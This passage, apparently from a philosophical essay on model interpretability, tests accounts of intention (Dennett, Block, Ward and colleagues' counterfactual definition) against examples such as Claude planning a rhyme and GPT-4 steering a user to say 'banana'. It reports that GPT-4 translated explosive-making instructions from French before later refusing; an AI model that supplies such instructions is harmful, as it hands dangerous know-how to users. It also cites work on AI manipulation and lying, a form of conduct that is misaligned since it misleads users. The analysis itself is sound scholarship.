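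A successful probe is also weak evidence of an intention on Dennett's account, because it predicts the model's output from hidden states. Dennett's test is whether attributing the intention helps an observer predict behaviour without looking inside the model. "Claude intends to rhyme" does this quite well. It lets the observer predict that a different first line will produce a different last word, and that a ban on "rabbit" will lead to "habit" or some other rhyme. "Claude intends to write 'rabbit'" adds much less, since an observer who knows only the first line has little reason to expect that word over another rhyme. Dennett's account thus supports an intention to rhyme more readily than an intention to write the specific word that the features encode.

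Critics have long complained that the test is too easy to pass, since one can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepts such cases as extremely simple ones, and points out that a thermostat has an equally easy mechanical explanation. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) offers a stronger objection, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast table. The machine would behave like an intelligent person but, Block argues, have no intelligence. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system works internally, and studies of hidden states can at least rule out some kinds of lookup table.

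### If the rhyme came for free

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal test for intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have left the garage alone if he could have had the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

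In a simplified form that leaves out random circumstances, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy $\pi$. The right side is the utility of an alternative $\hat\pi$ if the outcomes $Y$ were fixed at the values they have under $\pi$. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if the inequality holds and no smaller set would make it hold.

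To apply the condition to a couplet, suppose a rhyme adds 1 to the model's utility and a strained comparison subtracts 0.2. Writing "like a starving rabbit" then has a utility of 0.8, and a plain line that doesn't rhyme has 0. If the rhyme were guaranteed, the plain line's utility would rise to 1, above 0.8, so the model intends the rhyme. If a mention of hunger were guaranteed instead, the plain line's utility would stay at 0, so the mention of hunger is a side effect.

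The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Intention under this definition depends on what the agent believes. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

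Since nobody knows a language model's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intention. The researcher guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every such guarantee and keeps its original policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative. In a video game, one trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when the researchers put the coin in front of it, so it had not been running to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did adapt.

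Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. When instructed to get the user to say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" unprompted, but carried on when the user said "apple". The "apple" comparison makes this a decent test, because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't reacting to just any change in the prompt. Another test lacks such a comparison. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help, and recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. It may well be, but it would be useful to know how GPT-4 responds when the user adds something irrelevant.

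For Claude's couplet, a researcher could tell Claude that an editor will replace the last word with one that rhymes with "grab it". If the line no longer led up to a rhyme, then by this definition Claude had chosen the earlier words in order to rhyme. The test requires no access to hidden states, but Claude would have to understand and believe the remark.

Hidden states become relevant when the behavioural test is ambiguous. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, which would make it like Louis. Alternatively, it may have recognised the subject from the start and weighed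 helpfulness against harmlessness differently once the word appeared. A probe for "explosive" on the hidden states during the first translation could help decide between these explanations, provided that an intervention confirmed that the model used the information. The probe would then provide evidence about what the model took itself to be doing, a part of intention that behaviour alone may not establish.

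Like Dennett's account, the behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts, a weakness Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat turns the heating off when the sun warms the room, so by this test it had intended to warm the room. They think the ascription is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, but say it is unclear how well language models fit it.

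### "Planning" and "deliberately" in technical papers

Few technical papers adopt any of these accounts. Ward and colleagues point out that some avoid the issue. One paper on manipulation describes a system as behaving "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and one on lying defines a lie without mentioning an intention to deceive. Others use everyday words in a special sense. Dong and colleagues use "response planning" to mean that a probe predicts successfully, which none of these philosophers would accept as sufficient for an intention. Hanna and Ameisen's definition is much stricter. Its backward half covers Bratman's search for means, but the definition leaves out persistence and the exclusion of rivals.

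The word "deliberately" can mislead in the same way when it describes pre-caching. The sines that a network learned to compute in advance have a purpose only in the sense that a polar bear's thick fur does. The bear did not grow its fur deliberately, and the way training shaped the network is no reason to think that the network aims at anything as it runs.
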